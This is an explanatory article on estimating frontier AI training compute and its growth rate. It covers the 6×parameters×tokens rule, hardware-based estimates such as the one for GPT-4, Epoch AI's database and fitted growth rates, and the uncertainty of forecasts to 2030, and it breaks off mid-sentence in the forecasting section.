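# Forecasting the growth of frontier AI training compute

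## Training compute and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to train an AI model. During training, the chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far off its answers are, and adjust its parameters, the numerical weights that turn an input into an output. Researchers count the operations in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, the number of operations a chip can do in a second.

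The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models, the largest of their time, has grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 each year. The commonly quoted figure of 4.5 is the middle of that range. Epoch AI's earlier *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), the study that began the largest public record of these figures, estimated that training compute for deep-learning models (those built from many-layered neural networks) had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010, a fourfold rise each year. Growth seemed slower among the very large models that big companies began to train around 2015, with compute doubling about every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold each year.

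Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, gives forecasters one scale for comparing systems as different as a Go program, an image classifier and a chatbot. More compute also tends to improve performance, because models get better in a fairly regular way as developers add parameters and data, and both require more compute. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* argues that a good record of compute would let researchers tell how much progress comes from scale and how much from new algorithms, and would give regulators something concrete to write rules around. The European Union's AI Act already uses compute this way, putting extra requirements on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model to reach that scale, and over 30 had reached it by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

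Compute is an input, and more of it does not guarantee a more capable model. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, judged that Google's Gemini Ultra, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Meta's Llama 3 405B had used about as much compute as GPT-4 or more, but that weaker architectures kept them from surpassing its abilities.

### What the total includes

A training compute figure conventionally covers the final training run, which produced the released model. It includes pre-training, the long first stage on a large body of data, and in principle the fine-tuning that follows. Epoch AI's *Records*, which defines the fields in the organisation's database, describes training compute as the sum of the two. In practice, developers say little about fine-tuning, and the database's separate column for fine-tuning compute has an entry for only 260 of 3,731 models.

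The count excludes trial runs, failed attempts, side experiments and the compute used to serve the model to users. Researchers seldom report how much compute they used on the way to the final model, so nobody could build a long series that includes it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from evidence on a handful of models, that the whole development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run (a 90 percent interval). Leaving out the extra compute doesn't change the growth rate if that multiple holds steady, but if laboratories now use a larger share of their compute on experiments than they used to, the final-run series understates how fast their total use has grown.

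Compute estimates also depend on a convention about numerical precision. Chips can do arithmetic with 32, 16 or 8 bits per number, and they can do more operations per second with fewer bits. Patel and Nishball estimate that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has a peak of 99 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits and 198 × 10¹⁸ at 8 bits. Epoch AI counts all of these operations equally. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore record up to twice the compute on the same machines in the same time, although each operation is less precise.

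### Counting operations from the model's design

When a developer discloses the size of a model and the amount of data, anyone can work out the compute with a short multiplication. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to correct the parameters, and it costs about twice as much, because for each layer the chips must compute two things: how the error depends on the layer's weights, and how it depends on the layer's input, which they need in order to carry the correction back to the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts each of these at about the cost of one forward pass. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

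training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer that goes through the same data several times has to count the tokens each time.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The reference page *Compute FLOPs* calculates its training compute as 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's database lists 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

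The rule of six is a heuristic that can err in either direction. It can overestimate compute because it counts parameters that aren't used in arithmetic. The original Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, had about 210 million parameters, but about 62 million of them were in embedding tables, where the model only looks values up. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for this model is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the rule gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸, about a third too much. The rule can also underestimate compute because it omits the part of the work in a Transformer's attention layers that grows with the length of the text and does not depend on the number of parameters.

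A much bigger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts". The estimate should use only the active parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the database. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active, so using the total in the formula would overstate its compute more than tenfold.

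### Working back from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

The chip's maker publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a real run achieves. It is always well below one, because chips wait for data from memory, wait for one another across the network, and stand idle when something breaks. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, but when it built the first version of its database in 2022, it often assumed 10 percent. Raising the assumption from 10 to 30 percent triples the compute estimate. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has the information to do so.

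GPT-4 is the case where the hardware method matters most and has the least to stand on. OpenAI kept the details of the 2023 model's training to itself, so every input is second-hand. In July 2023 Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published details that they said they had gathered from many sources. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that repeats leaked details, gives about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation. An A100 has a peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16 bits. With the middle of each range, 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and 34 percent, the sum is:

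25,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 8.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The low and high ends of the two ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The entry in Epoch AI's database is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also uses 90 to 100 days for the run, a figure from the same database.

Patel and Nishball estimate about 20,000 A100s, while the leak gives 25,000. The smaller cluster would need about 42 percent utilisation to reach the same total in 95 days, which is possible but does not match the figure in the leak. However, both sources give the total as exactly 2.15 × 10²⁵, so they probably share an origin and should not count as independent evidence. OpenAI has not confirmed the utilisation figure in particular.

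The two methods agree well when a developer discloses enough to use both. Meta reported 1.72 million A100 hours for Llama 2-70B (2023), which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. The operation count, 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10²³, and Epoch AI records 8.1 × 10²³. In an earlier check on several models, Epoch AI found that the two methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Those models were well documented, so the check is little guide to the accuracy of estimates for a model like GPT-4, where the inputs rather than the formula are in doubt.

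If both kinds of information are missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores as a last resort. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses them to find the compute that would match the undisclosed model's scores. Because many recent frontier models have undisclosed compute, the newest part of the record is the least reliable.

### Epoch AI's database

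The 2022 study had compute figures for just over 120 systems. The database that grew out of it lists 3,731 models, and 1,429 of them have a compute estimate. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and thin before 2010.

Most analyses of growth start from the 1,128 models that Epoch AI marks as notable. A model qualifies by meeting any one of the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*:

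- over 5,000 citations (the database's front page still gives the older threshold of 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- over a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark or a comparable test;
- historical significance;
- equal importance on some other ground, at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff.

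Only the cost criterion depends on scale, so a model that is cheap to train can be notable. The training compute of notable models from 2023 ranges from 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for PeptideBERT, a small biology model, to 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a billionfold difference.

Each record also has a confidence grade, which Epoch AI defines as a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. An estimate that needs only a guess at utilisation still counts as Confident, because utilisation usually falls within a narrow range. MedBERT, a medical model, is graded Likely because its developers did not report the arithmetic precision, which could change the result fourfold. A single grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and it describes whichever is least certain, usually compute.

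Epoch AI grades its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Speculative. Taken literally, that grade implies a range from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of the range is above the 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch lists for Grok 4, which xAI released more than two years later, and hardly anyone would defend a figure that high for GPT-4. The grade is a coarse label for estimates that rest on hearsay, not a careful error bar for this particular model.

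### Notable models, the running top N and the largest run

"Growth in training compute" can refer to quite different sets of models. Growth measured across all notable models describes the whole field, including small academic projects.

Researchers usually define the frontier as a running top N. A model enters the set if it was among the N largest by compute when it was released, and it stays there after others overtake it. Cottier and colleagues used N = 10, which kept 41 of the 276 models they began with from October 2015 to the end of 2023. Epoch AI also used the top 10 as late as September 2025, but now describes frontier models as the top 5, a narrower set of 138 models. The choice of N affects the growth rate, so two "frontier" growth rates may differ partly because they use different values of N.

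A regulator or a power company may care most about the single largest run, but it makes a poor statistical series because it rises in infrequent, large jumps. In Epoch AI's list, Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record for fourteen months from December 2023, until xAI's Grok 3 surpassed it in February 2025 with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven times as much. Each jump also depends on one estimate, often a doubtful one, whereas independent errors partly cancel in the larger sets.

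### Growth factors, orders of magnitude and doubling times

If compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by the same growth factor g every year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

which is the equation of a straight line. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up is a tenfold increase, constant growth therefore looks straight, faster growth looks steeper, and a slowdown shows as a bend. The slope, log₁₀ g, is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, per year. For 4.5x per year it is 0.65. The doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g, about 5.5 months for the same rate.

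| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time (months) | Time to grow tenfold (months) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 | 25 | 243x |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 | 20 | 1,024x |
| 4.5x | 0.65 | 5.5 | 18 | 1,845x |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 | 17 | 3,125x |

The doubling times for growth of 4x and 5x per year differ by less than a month, but after five years the faster rate yields about three times as much compute.

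In the two worked examples, compute rose from 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, a 68-fold increase in 2.8 years. That is 1.83 OOM, or 0.65 OOM a year, which matches the figure of 4.5x per year. The match is weak evidence because, over so short a period, an error in either compute estimate changes the rate substantially. If the GPT-4 figure is three times too high, the true rate between the two models was 3.0x a year, and if it is three times too low, 6.7x. In a ten-year comparison, the same error in the final model's estimate would shift a measured rate of 4.5x only to 4.0x or 5.0x.

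## Growth rates fitted to the historical record

A growth rate calculated from two models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, depends heavily on both estimates. A log-linear fit spreads that dependence over every model in the chosen set. The analyst plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and finds the straight line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If tᵢ is the release date of model i in years, yᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages, the slope of the line is

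b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

and the growth factor is 10ᵇ. Models far from the average date count most in this sum, so a wrong estimate at either end of the record tilts the line more than a wrong estimate in the middle.

The uncertainty of the slope is roughly

standard error of b ≈ σ / (s × √n)

where σ is the typical scatter of the points around the line, s is the standard deviation of the release dates, and n is the number of models. Individual models can lie a long way from the line while the slope itself is fairly well known, as long as there are many models and they span many years. A fit to only the last two or three years has a small s and a small n, and its interval is usually too wide to be much use.

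### The three eras of the 2022 study

Epoch AI's 2022 study fitted lines of this kind to 121 systems from 1952 to 2022. For the 19 systems before 2010, compute doubled every 21.3 months (95 percent interval 17.0 to 29.3), or grew about 1.5x a year. Better chips alone could supply that much growth, since transistor density was doubling roughly every two years.

From 2010, as deep learning took hold, the doubling time fell to 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2) across all 98 models, meaning that training compute grew 4.4x a year. The fit has an R² of 0.70, so release date accounts for 70 percent of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Starting the fit in 2012 gives a similar doubling time of 5.7 months. In 2018, OpenAI published a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, based on just 15 systems.

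The study also described a third era, which began in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, when companies started to train models with 10 to 100 times the compute the existing trend suggested. A separate line through 16 of these large models gave a doubling time of 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1), while compute for the 72 "regular-scale" models doubled every 5.7 months. These two rates could not both have lasted, because the regular-scale models would have closed a hundredfold gap in about seven years and then overtaken the large ones. Either the slower trend was temporary, or it resulted from how the researchers divided the models into two groups.

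There was good reason to doubt that the large models formed a separate group. The researchers picked them by judgement and only afterwards found a statistical threshold that roughly reproduced their choice. They also had very few, only 16. When they started the series in 2016 and used 19 models, the doubling time was 10.7 months, with an interval from 7.9 to 25.6. Among record-setting models alone, training compute grew just as fast after September 2015 as before. The researchers acknowledged that the slower rate might be noise and expressed little confidence in the distinction between the two groups.

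### The 2024 update

By May 2024 Epoch AI had refitted the record using 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the earlier study. It replaced the large-scale series with a running top 10 and also analyzed language models and three companies separately.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
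| Notable models | from February 2022 | 4.4x | 1.5x–11.8x |
| Top 10 by compute | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Top 10 by compute, without two AlphaGo models | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | from about mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
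| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

These are 90 percent intervals, although those for the top language models and for Meta are labeled 90 percent in one place and 80 percent in another. The researchers calculated them with a bootstrap. They resampled the models at random, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, refitted the line, and repeated this many times. The interval is the spread of the resulting slopes, and it measures how much the slope depends on which models are in the set.

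In the first two rows, the central estimate for the 27 months after February 2022 is close to the one for the whole period. But the data for those months would also fit growth as slow as 1.5x or as fast as 11.8x a year, so they are too imprecise to establish whether the trend had continued or stopped.

Training compute for language models grew unusually fast, at 9.5x a year, but much of that speed probably came from a low starting point. The series begins in June 2017, when researchers published the Transformer and language models were far smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds. They could grow faster than the frontier until they reached it, around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. Among the ten largest language models, growth after that point was 5.0x a year, assuming that the growth rate changed at the catch-up date without a jump in compute. Allowing a jump gives a later rate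 of 6.7x (3.5x to 9.3x) and fits the data about equally well. Epoch AI settled on about 5x but said that the evidence was also consistent with rates up to 7x.

The company series use each firm's own running top 10 and have wide intervals. Narrower selections have even wider ones. A fit to OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone gives 10.9x a year, with an interval as wide as 4.0x to 62.6x because there were only five of them.

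The fits in these rows use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent fits would be. GPT-4, for example, is a notable model, a frontier model, a large language model and an OpenAI model, so it appears in four of the series, and an error in its estimate would affect all four.

A similar problem makes the intervals too narrow. Epoch AI lists Google's PaLM, from April 2022, as a notable model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It separately lists Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which Google made by training PaLM further, with 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, because it includes the base model's pre-training compute in the total. One training run accounts for nearly all of the compute in these four entries, but a bootstrap treats them as four independent observations.

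### Straight, bent and broken lines

A single straight line assumes that growth kept the same pace throughout. Epoch AI tested that assumption in 2024 by fitting four shapes to the same data. On a logarithmic chart they look like this:

- A simple exponential is one straight line.
- A kinked exponential is two straight lines that meet at a date T. The growth rate changes at T, but compute does not jump.
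- A discontinuous exponential is two straight lines that need not meet, so both the rate and the level can change at T.
- A hyperbolic curve keeps getting steeper, because the growth rate itself rises as compute rises.

For the second and third shapes, the researchers set T to the date that gave the best score, excluding dates that would leave fewer than ten models on one side.

A kinked line can always fit the past at least as well as a straight one, even if the bend follows nothing but noise. A fair comparison has to charge for the extra flexibility. The Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC, does this with the formula

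BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters in the shape, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of that shape. A lower score is better. With 333 models, ln n is about 5.8, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it reduces −2 ln L by more than 5.8.

The researchers also used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the models into ten groups, fitted each shape to nine of them, and measured its squared error on the tenth. They did this for each group in turn and averaged the errors. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples to see how often a more complicated shape scored better than the straight line.

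For notable models, the straight line had the lowest BIC, at 1,351.9, followed by the hyperbolic curve at 1,354.5, the kinked line at 1,358.1 and the discontinuous line at 1,361.3. Their cross-validation errors were nearly equal, between 3.24 and 3.28. These appear to be squared errors in base-10 logarithms, which would mean that a typical notable model lies 1.8 orders of magnitude, or about sixtyfold, from the line. With that much scatter, a modest change in the growth rate would be hard to detect. The kinked line scored better than the straight one in 42 percent of the bootstrap samples, and Epoch did not rule out an acceleration.

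The kinked fit also shows why the BIC's penalty is necessary. It put the bend in December 2018 and growth after that at 5.6x a year, but the interval for that rate ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. In some bootstrap samples, the best-fitting bend fell near the end of the data, so a handful of models determined the slope after it.

The frontier models gave a much clearer result. The table shows the BIC and growth rate for each shape, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs from 2017. The growth rate is for the period after the break, or for the whole period if the shape is a straight line.

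| Shape | BIC, all top-10 models | Growth per year | BIC without the two AlphaGo models | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 239.3 | 5.26x (4.86x–5.69x) | 222.4 | 5.30x (4.90x–5.73x) |
| Kinked | 201.4 | 3.33x (2.78x–4.12x) | 201.5 | 4.17x (3.58x–4.86x) |
| Discontinuous | 195.1 | 4.35x (3.71x–5.34x) | 203.2 | 4.82x (3.80x–5.99x) |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | – | 261.6 | – |

Both shapes with a break had a better BIC than the straight line in every bootstrap sample, with or without the AlphaGo models, while the hyperbolic curve did not in any. So growth in frontier training compute did not accelerate steadily from 2010 to 2024, and a single exponential describes it poorly.

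Cross-validation supports the break less strongly. With the AlphaGo models included, adding a break reduced the error from 0.74 for the straight line to 0.63 for the kinked line and 0.60 for the discontinuous one. Without them, the errors were practically the same, at 0.53 for the straight line, 0.51 for the kinked line and 0.54 for the discontinuous one. The test also leaves out models scattered through the record, most of which have known models before and after them, so a shape that predicts them well can still be a bad guide to the years after the last data point.

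BIC and cross-validation error can favor different fits. For Google DeepMind's models, a discontinuous line had a far better BIC than a straight one (152.5 against 186.2) but a larger cross-validation error (1.50 against 1.37). The researchers kept the straight line.

### The slowdown around 2018

The best-fitting date for the change in frontier compute's growth rate was January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. According to Epoch AI, frontier compute grew 6.9x a year (5.9x to 8.0x) up to June 2020, so a later rate of about 4x a year is a large drop.

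*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already reported a slowdown in the same database. Lohn kept only the models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. He found that a kinked line fitted them better than a straight one by 32 points of BIC, where 5 to 10 points would count as strong evidence. Epoch AI places Lohn's kink at around 2017. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth at the start of the 2020s.

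Lohn also applied Akaike's criterion and put the chance that the straight line was the better description at one in fifty million. This calculation compares only two shapes, and both could be wrong. It also assumes that the points scatter independently around one of them, but successive record-setting models are not independent in that way. The result therefore should not be taken as the chance that growth had kept its pace.

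The cause of the slowdown is less certain than the slowdown itself. Lohn thought rising costs and diminishing returns were already holding companies back. The gaps between OpenAI's releases had doubled each time, from about 250 days between the first two GPT models to 500 and then 1,000, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it had not begun training GPT-5.

Epoch AI's explanation is a "compute overhang", meaning that far more computing power was available than researchers were using. On this account, most machine-learning experiments before 2018 were small for the hardware of the time. Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up very quickly on modest groups of graphics chips. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. Epoch called this explanation plausible but said it was not confident in it and lacked the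 information to identify the cause.

If rising costs had slowed growth, it should have kept slowing as runs became more expensive, whereas using up a reserve of idle capacity should have caused a single drop to a steady lower rate. Later fits favour the second pattern, with frontier growth since 2020 at about 5x a year and no sign of a further decline. Training compute for language models followed a similar pattern, growing quickly from a low base and then more slowly once the models had caught up. Neither point shows that running out of idle capacity caused the slowdown, because a one-off drop could have had other causes.

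### AlphaGo and the definition of the frontier

The size of the slowdown depends a good deal on whether the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI used to list them as the first two models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the training compute of any earlier model. It left them out of its preferred frontier fit as unusual cases, because they learned by playing Go and most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

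Including the two AlphaGo models lowers the later growth rate in the kinked fit from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. The two lines in that fit have to meet, and these very high points just before the break raise the point where they do. The second line then starts too high and has to be flatter to reach the models of 2023 and 2024. A discontinuous fit mostly avoids this problem because its second line can start wherever the later data put it, and including the AlphaGo models lowers its rate only from 4.8x to 4.35x. With those models included, the discontinuous fit also has a better BIC than the kinked one, 195.1 against 201.4. The 3.3x figure therefore results from both keeping the outliers and using the kinked fit, which fits the data less well.

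The current data may make this argument obsolete. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰, below the old threshold of 10²³ by factors of at least 290 and 150. Both are also well below GNMT, the translation system Google published in 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹. The first listed model above 10²³ FLOP is now AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, from October 2019.

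Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database documentation does not mention the revision. The new figures may leave out the simulated games and count only the compute used to adjust the networks, which would explain a drop of this size. In that case, Epoch would have changed what it counts rather than corrected a mistake. Either way, the two models would no longer stand out in a fit to the current data, and the resulting growth rate should be closer to the one fitted without them than to the 3.3x figure.

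The definition of "frontier" affected the estimated growth rate even more. In the 2022 study, a model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for the surrounding two-year window. Epoch AI applied this rule to its 2024 data and estimated growth of 3.7x a year (3.4x to 4.0x) since 2010, compared with 5.3x a year using the running top 10.

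The two rules select quite different models. Under the old rule, the threshold moves with the average notable model, so a fairly small model can qualify if others of its time are even smaller. The series then follows the growth of the whole field, which was 4.1x. Under the top-10 rule, the threshold is the size of the tenth-largest model so far, which can only rise. However, this threshold is low in the early years, when the record contains few models and a large share of them qualify. This probably makes the top-10 line a little steeper at the start, which is another reason to prefer fits that begin later.

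The choice of N, the number of models in the running top, makes little difference over the full 14 years. For every N from 5 to 20, the straight-line growth rate since 2010 was between 5.15x and 5.44x, and a line with a break had a better BIC in all the bootstrap samples. This check does not cover the post-2018 rate separately. That period has fewer models, so the choice of N could matter more there.

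### Where the figure of 4.5 comes from

Having compared all these fits, Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth as 4x to 5x a year and using that as the baseline for forecasts. It also checked the range by projecting forward from GPT-3 to the largest models of 2023. None of Epoch's trend estimates is exactly 4.5x, the middle of that range, though several are close:

- **4.4x since 2010, for notable models.** This has been Epoch AI's headline number since at least September 2025. It does not match the regression published with it. That regression, on 428 models up to September 2025, gives 4.7x with a 90 percent interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, as Epoch AI reports below the chart. The headline is inside the interval, so the gap is of no statistical importance, but anyone quoting the interval should quote 4.7x with it.
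- **4.6x, for the projection of future models.** Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes this as the historical trend and assumes in its median scenario that it will last until 2030. The scenario also has spending on the largest cluster growing about 3x a year. That rate is no independent support for the 4.6x, because the researchers worked it out from the compute trend in the first place.
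- **4.8x since 2020, for frontier models.** This figure is in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.
- **5x since 2020, for frontier language models.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives this rate for the top 5 models, and Epoch AI gives the 90 percent interval as 4x to 6x.

Most of the differences come from which models each fit includes and when it starts. The lower figures cover all notable models since 2010, including academic projects thousands of times smaller than the largest models, while the higher figures cover only the largest models since 2020. A frontier series that starts in 2010 includes the fast growth before 2018 and gives an even higher rate of 5.3x. The interval for that fit excludes 4.5x, but it uses a single straight line for the whole period, and a line with a break scored better in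 every bootstrap sample.

The fitted growth rate also depends on when the data end. Epoch AI says that compute among the top 5 has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Growth of that size takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so if the period starts in January 2020, it ends in about September 2025, more than a year before the date on the dashboard. The 5x rate may therefore barely reflect the models of 2026.

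The most recent years bias the growth estimate for notable models upwards, because they contain too many large models and too few small ones. A very expensive model can enter the database as soon as it comes out, since its cost alone makes it notable, but a small model may not qualify until it has gathered enough citations, which can take years. Epoch AI describes this lag as one reason why the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. This bias could partly explain why the estimate rose from 4.1x in 2024 to 4.7x in the later regression, and the estimate for the same years may fall as small models are added.

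None of the intervals allows for an error that affects many compute estimates in the same direction. Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased on average. If they were all too high by the same factor, the fitted line would move up but keep its slope, whereas a bias that grew over time would change the slope. If the newest estimates were twice the true values and the error had built up evenly over six years, a measured rate of 5x per year would correspond to a true rate of about 4.5x, since 2^(1/6) is about 1.12. A gradual move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could produce a drift of this size.

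The choice between the published growth rates makes little difference to a short forecast. Forecasts based on 4.4x and 5x a year differ by 14 percent after one year and by a factor of 1.9 after five.

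## Projecting the series forward and measuring the uncertainty

A growth rate of 4x to 5x a year describes the average path of training compute. The largest run in a given future year will be above or below that path, even if the rate is exactly right. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the rate, while a prediction interval should contain the future observation itself. The prediction interval is therefore wider, because it also has to allow for scatter around the path and for future shocks. How much wider depends mainly on whether compute returns to its old path after a shock.

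### Fixed trend or random walk

Let y(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the compute of the largest training run up to year t. A fixed log-linear trend with scatter is

y(t) = a + bt + e(t)

where a is the starting level, b is the yearly growth in OOM, and e(t) is that year's deviation from the line, independent of the deviations in other years. A random walk with drift is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

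where μ is the average yearly step and n(t) is a shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Adding up the steps from year 0 gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

This is the same straight line as before, but with the sum of every past shock in place of a single deviation.

Suppose the true growth rate is 4.5x a year and one developer trains a model with three times as much compute as the trend line predicts. Under the fixed trend, expected compute returns to the line the next year, so the record would grow only 1.5-fold that year and the forecast for 2030 would not change. Under the random walk, the record would grow 4.5-fold from its new level, and every later forecast would be three times higher.

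A shock to training compute could either persist or fade. A company that builds an unusually large cluster still has it for the next model, and its rivals may feel they have to match it, so the shock would persist. But if an early large run only brings forward a step the company would have taken anyway, the shock would fade as funding and chip supply caught up.

### How fast the errors grow

A random-walk forecast starts at the last observation, y(T), and adds the average past yearly step, called the drift, for each year ahead. The average of T yearly steps is (y(T) − y(0)) / T, because the intermediate observations cancel. The estimated drift therefore depends only on the first and last observations, whereas a fitted line uses every point.

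If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is

σ²(τ + τ²/T)

The first term comes from the τ future shocks, which are independent, so their variances add up to τσ². The second comes from error in the estimated drift. The drift is an average of T steps, so its variance is σ²/T, and the forecast multiplies its error by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the record T. A longer record shrinks the second term but not the first. In a fixed trend, by contrast, the scatter adds the same variance at every horizon, and only the error in the fitted line grows.

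Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of past technologies. They collected yearly data on 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they made forecasts from past dates, estimating the drift and volatility from the previous six years of data and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

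The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks persist from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting 63 percent of each year's shock carry over into the next year's step. They also found that forecasts improved with more past data, at least up to 16 years of it. At long horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

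Farmer and Lafond favor the random walk because it forecast more accurately than a fixed trend, particularly at short horizons. Most of their series were too short to test directly whether shocks persist. The training compute series is also too short for that test, and it measures a quantity rather than a unit cost. This difference matters because, in their exploratory work on production volumes, volumes seemed more likely than costs to depart systematically from an exponential. Their results support the form of the error formula, but they are not a test of it on anything like training compute.

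### A projection from July 2025 to July 2030

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Five years of steady growth from there gives:

| Growth per year | Growth over five years | Largest run in July 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 605x | 3.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 4.2x | 1,307x | 6.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 4.5x | 1,845x | 9.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 4.9x | 2,825x | 1.4 × 10³⁰ |

The rates of 3.6x, 4.2x and 4.9x are the low end, centre and high end of Epoch AI's fit to frontier models after 2018. Uncertainty in the slope changes the 2030 figure by a factor of only about 2.2 in either direction. Using that factor as the uncertainty of the whole forecast assumes that compute will stay exactly on the fitted trend line.

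For a random walk, the forecast also needs a value of σ. Take 0.25 OOM a year, which is an assumption: in a typical year, the record ends up a factor of 1.8 above or below where average growth would have put it. With T = 7, roughly the time from the 2018 slowdown to Grok 4, and τ = 5, the standard deviation of the forecast is

0.25 × √(5 + 25/7) = 0.73 OOM

A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the central forecast, which is 1.2 OOM, or a factor of 16. With central growth of 4.5x a year, the interval runs from 5.8 × 10²⁸ to 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP, equivalent to average growth of 2.6x to 7.8x a year. The upper end is a purely statistical bound because the formula leaves out limits on money, chips and electricity.

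The width depends heavily on the assumed σ:

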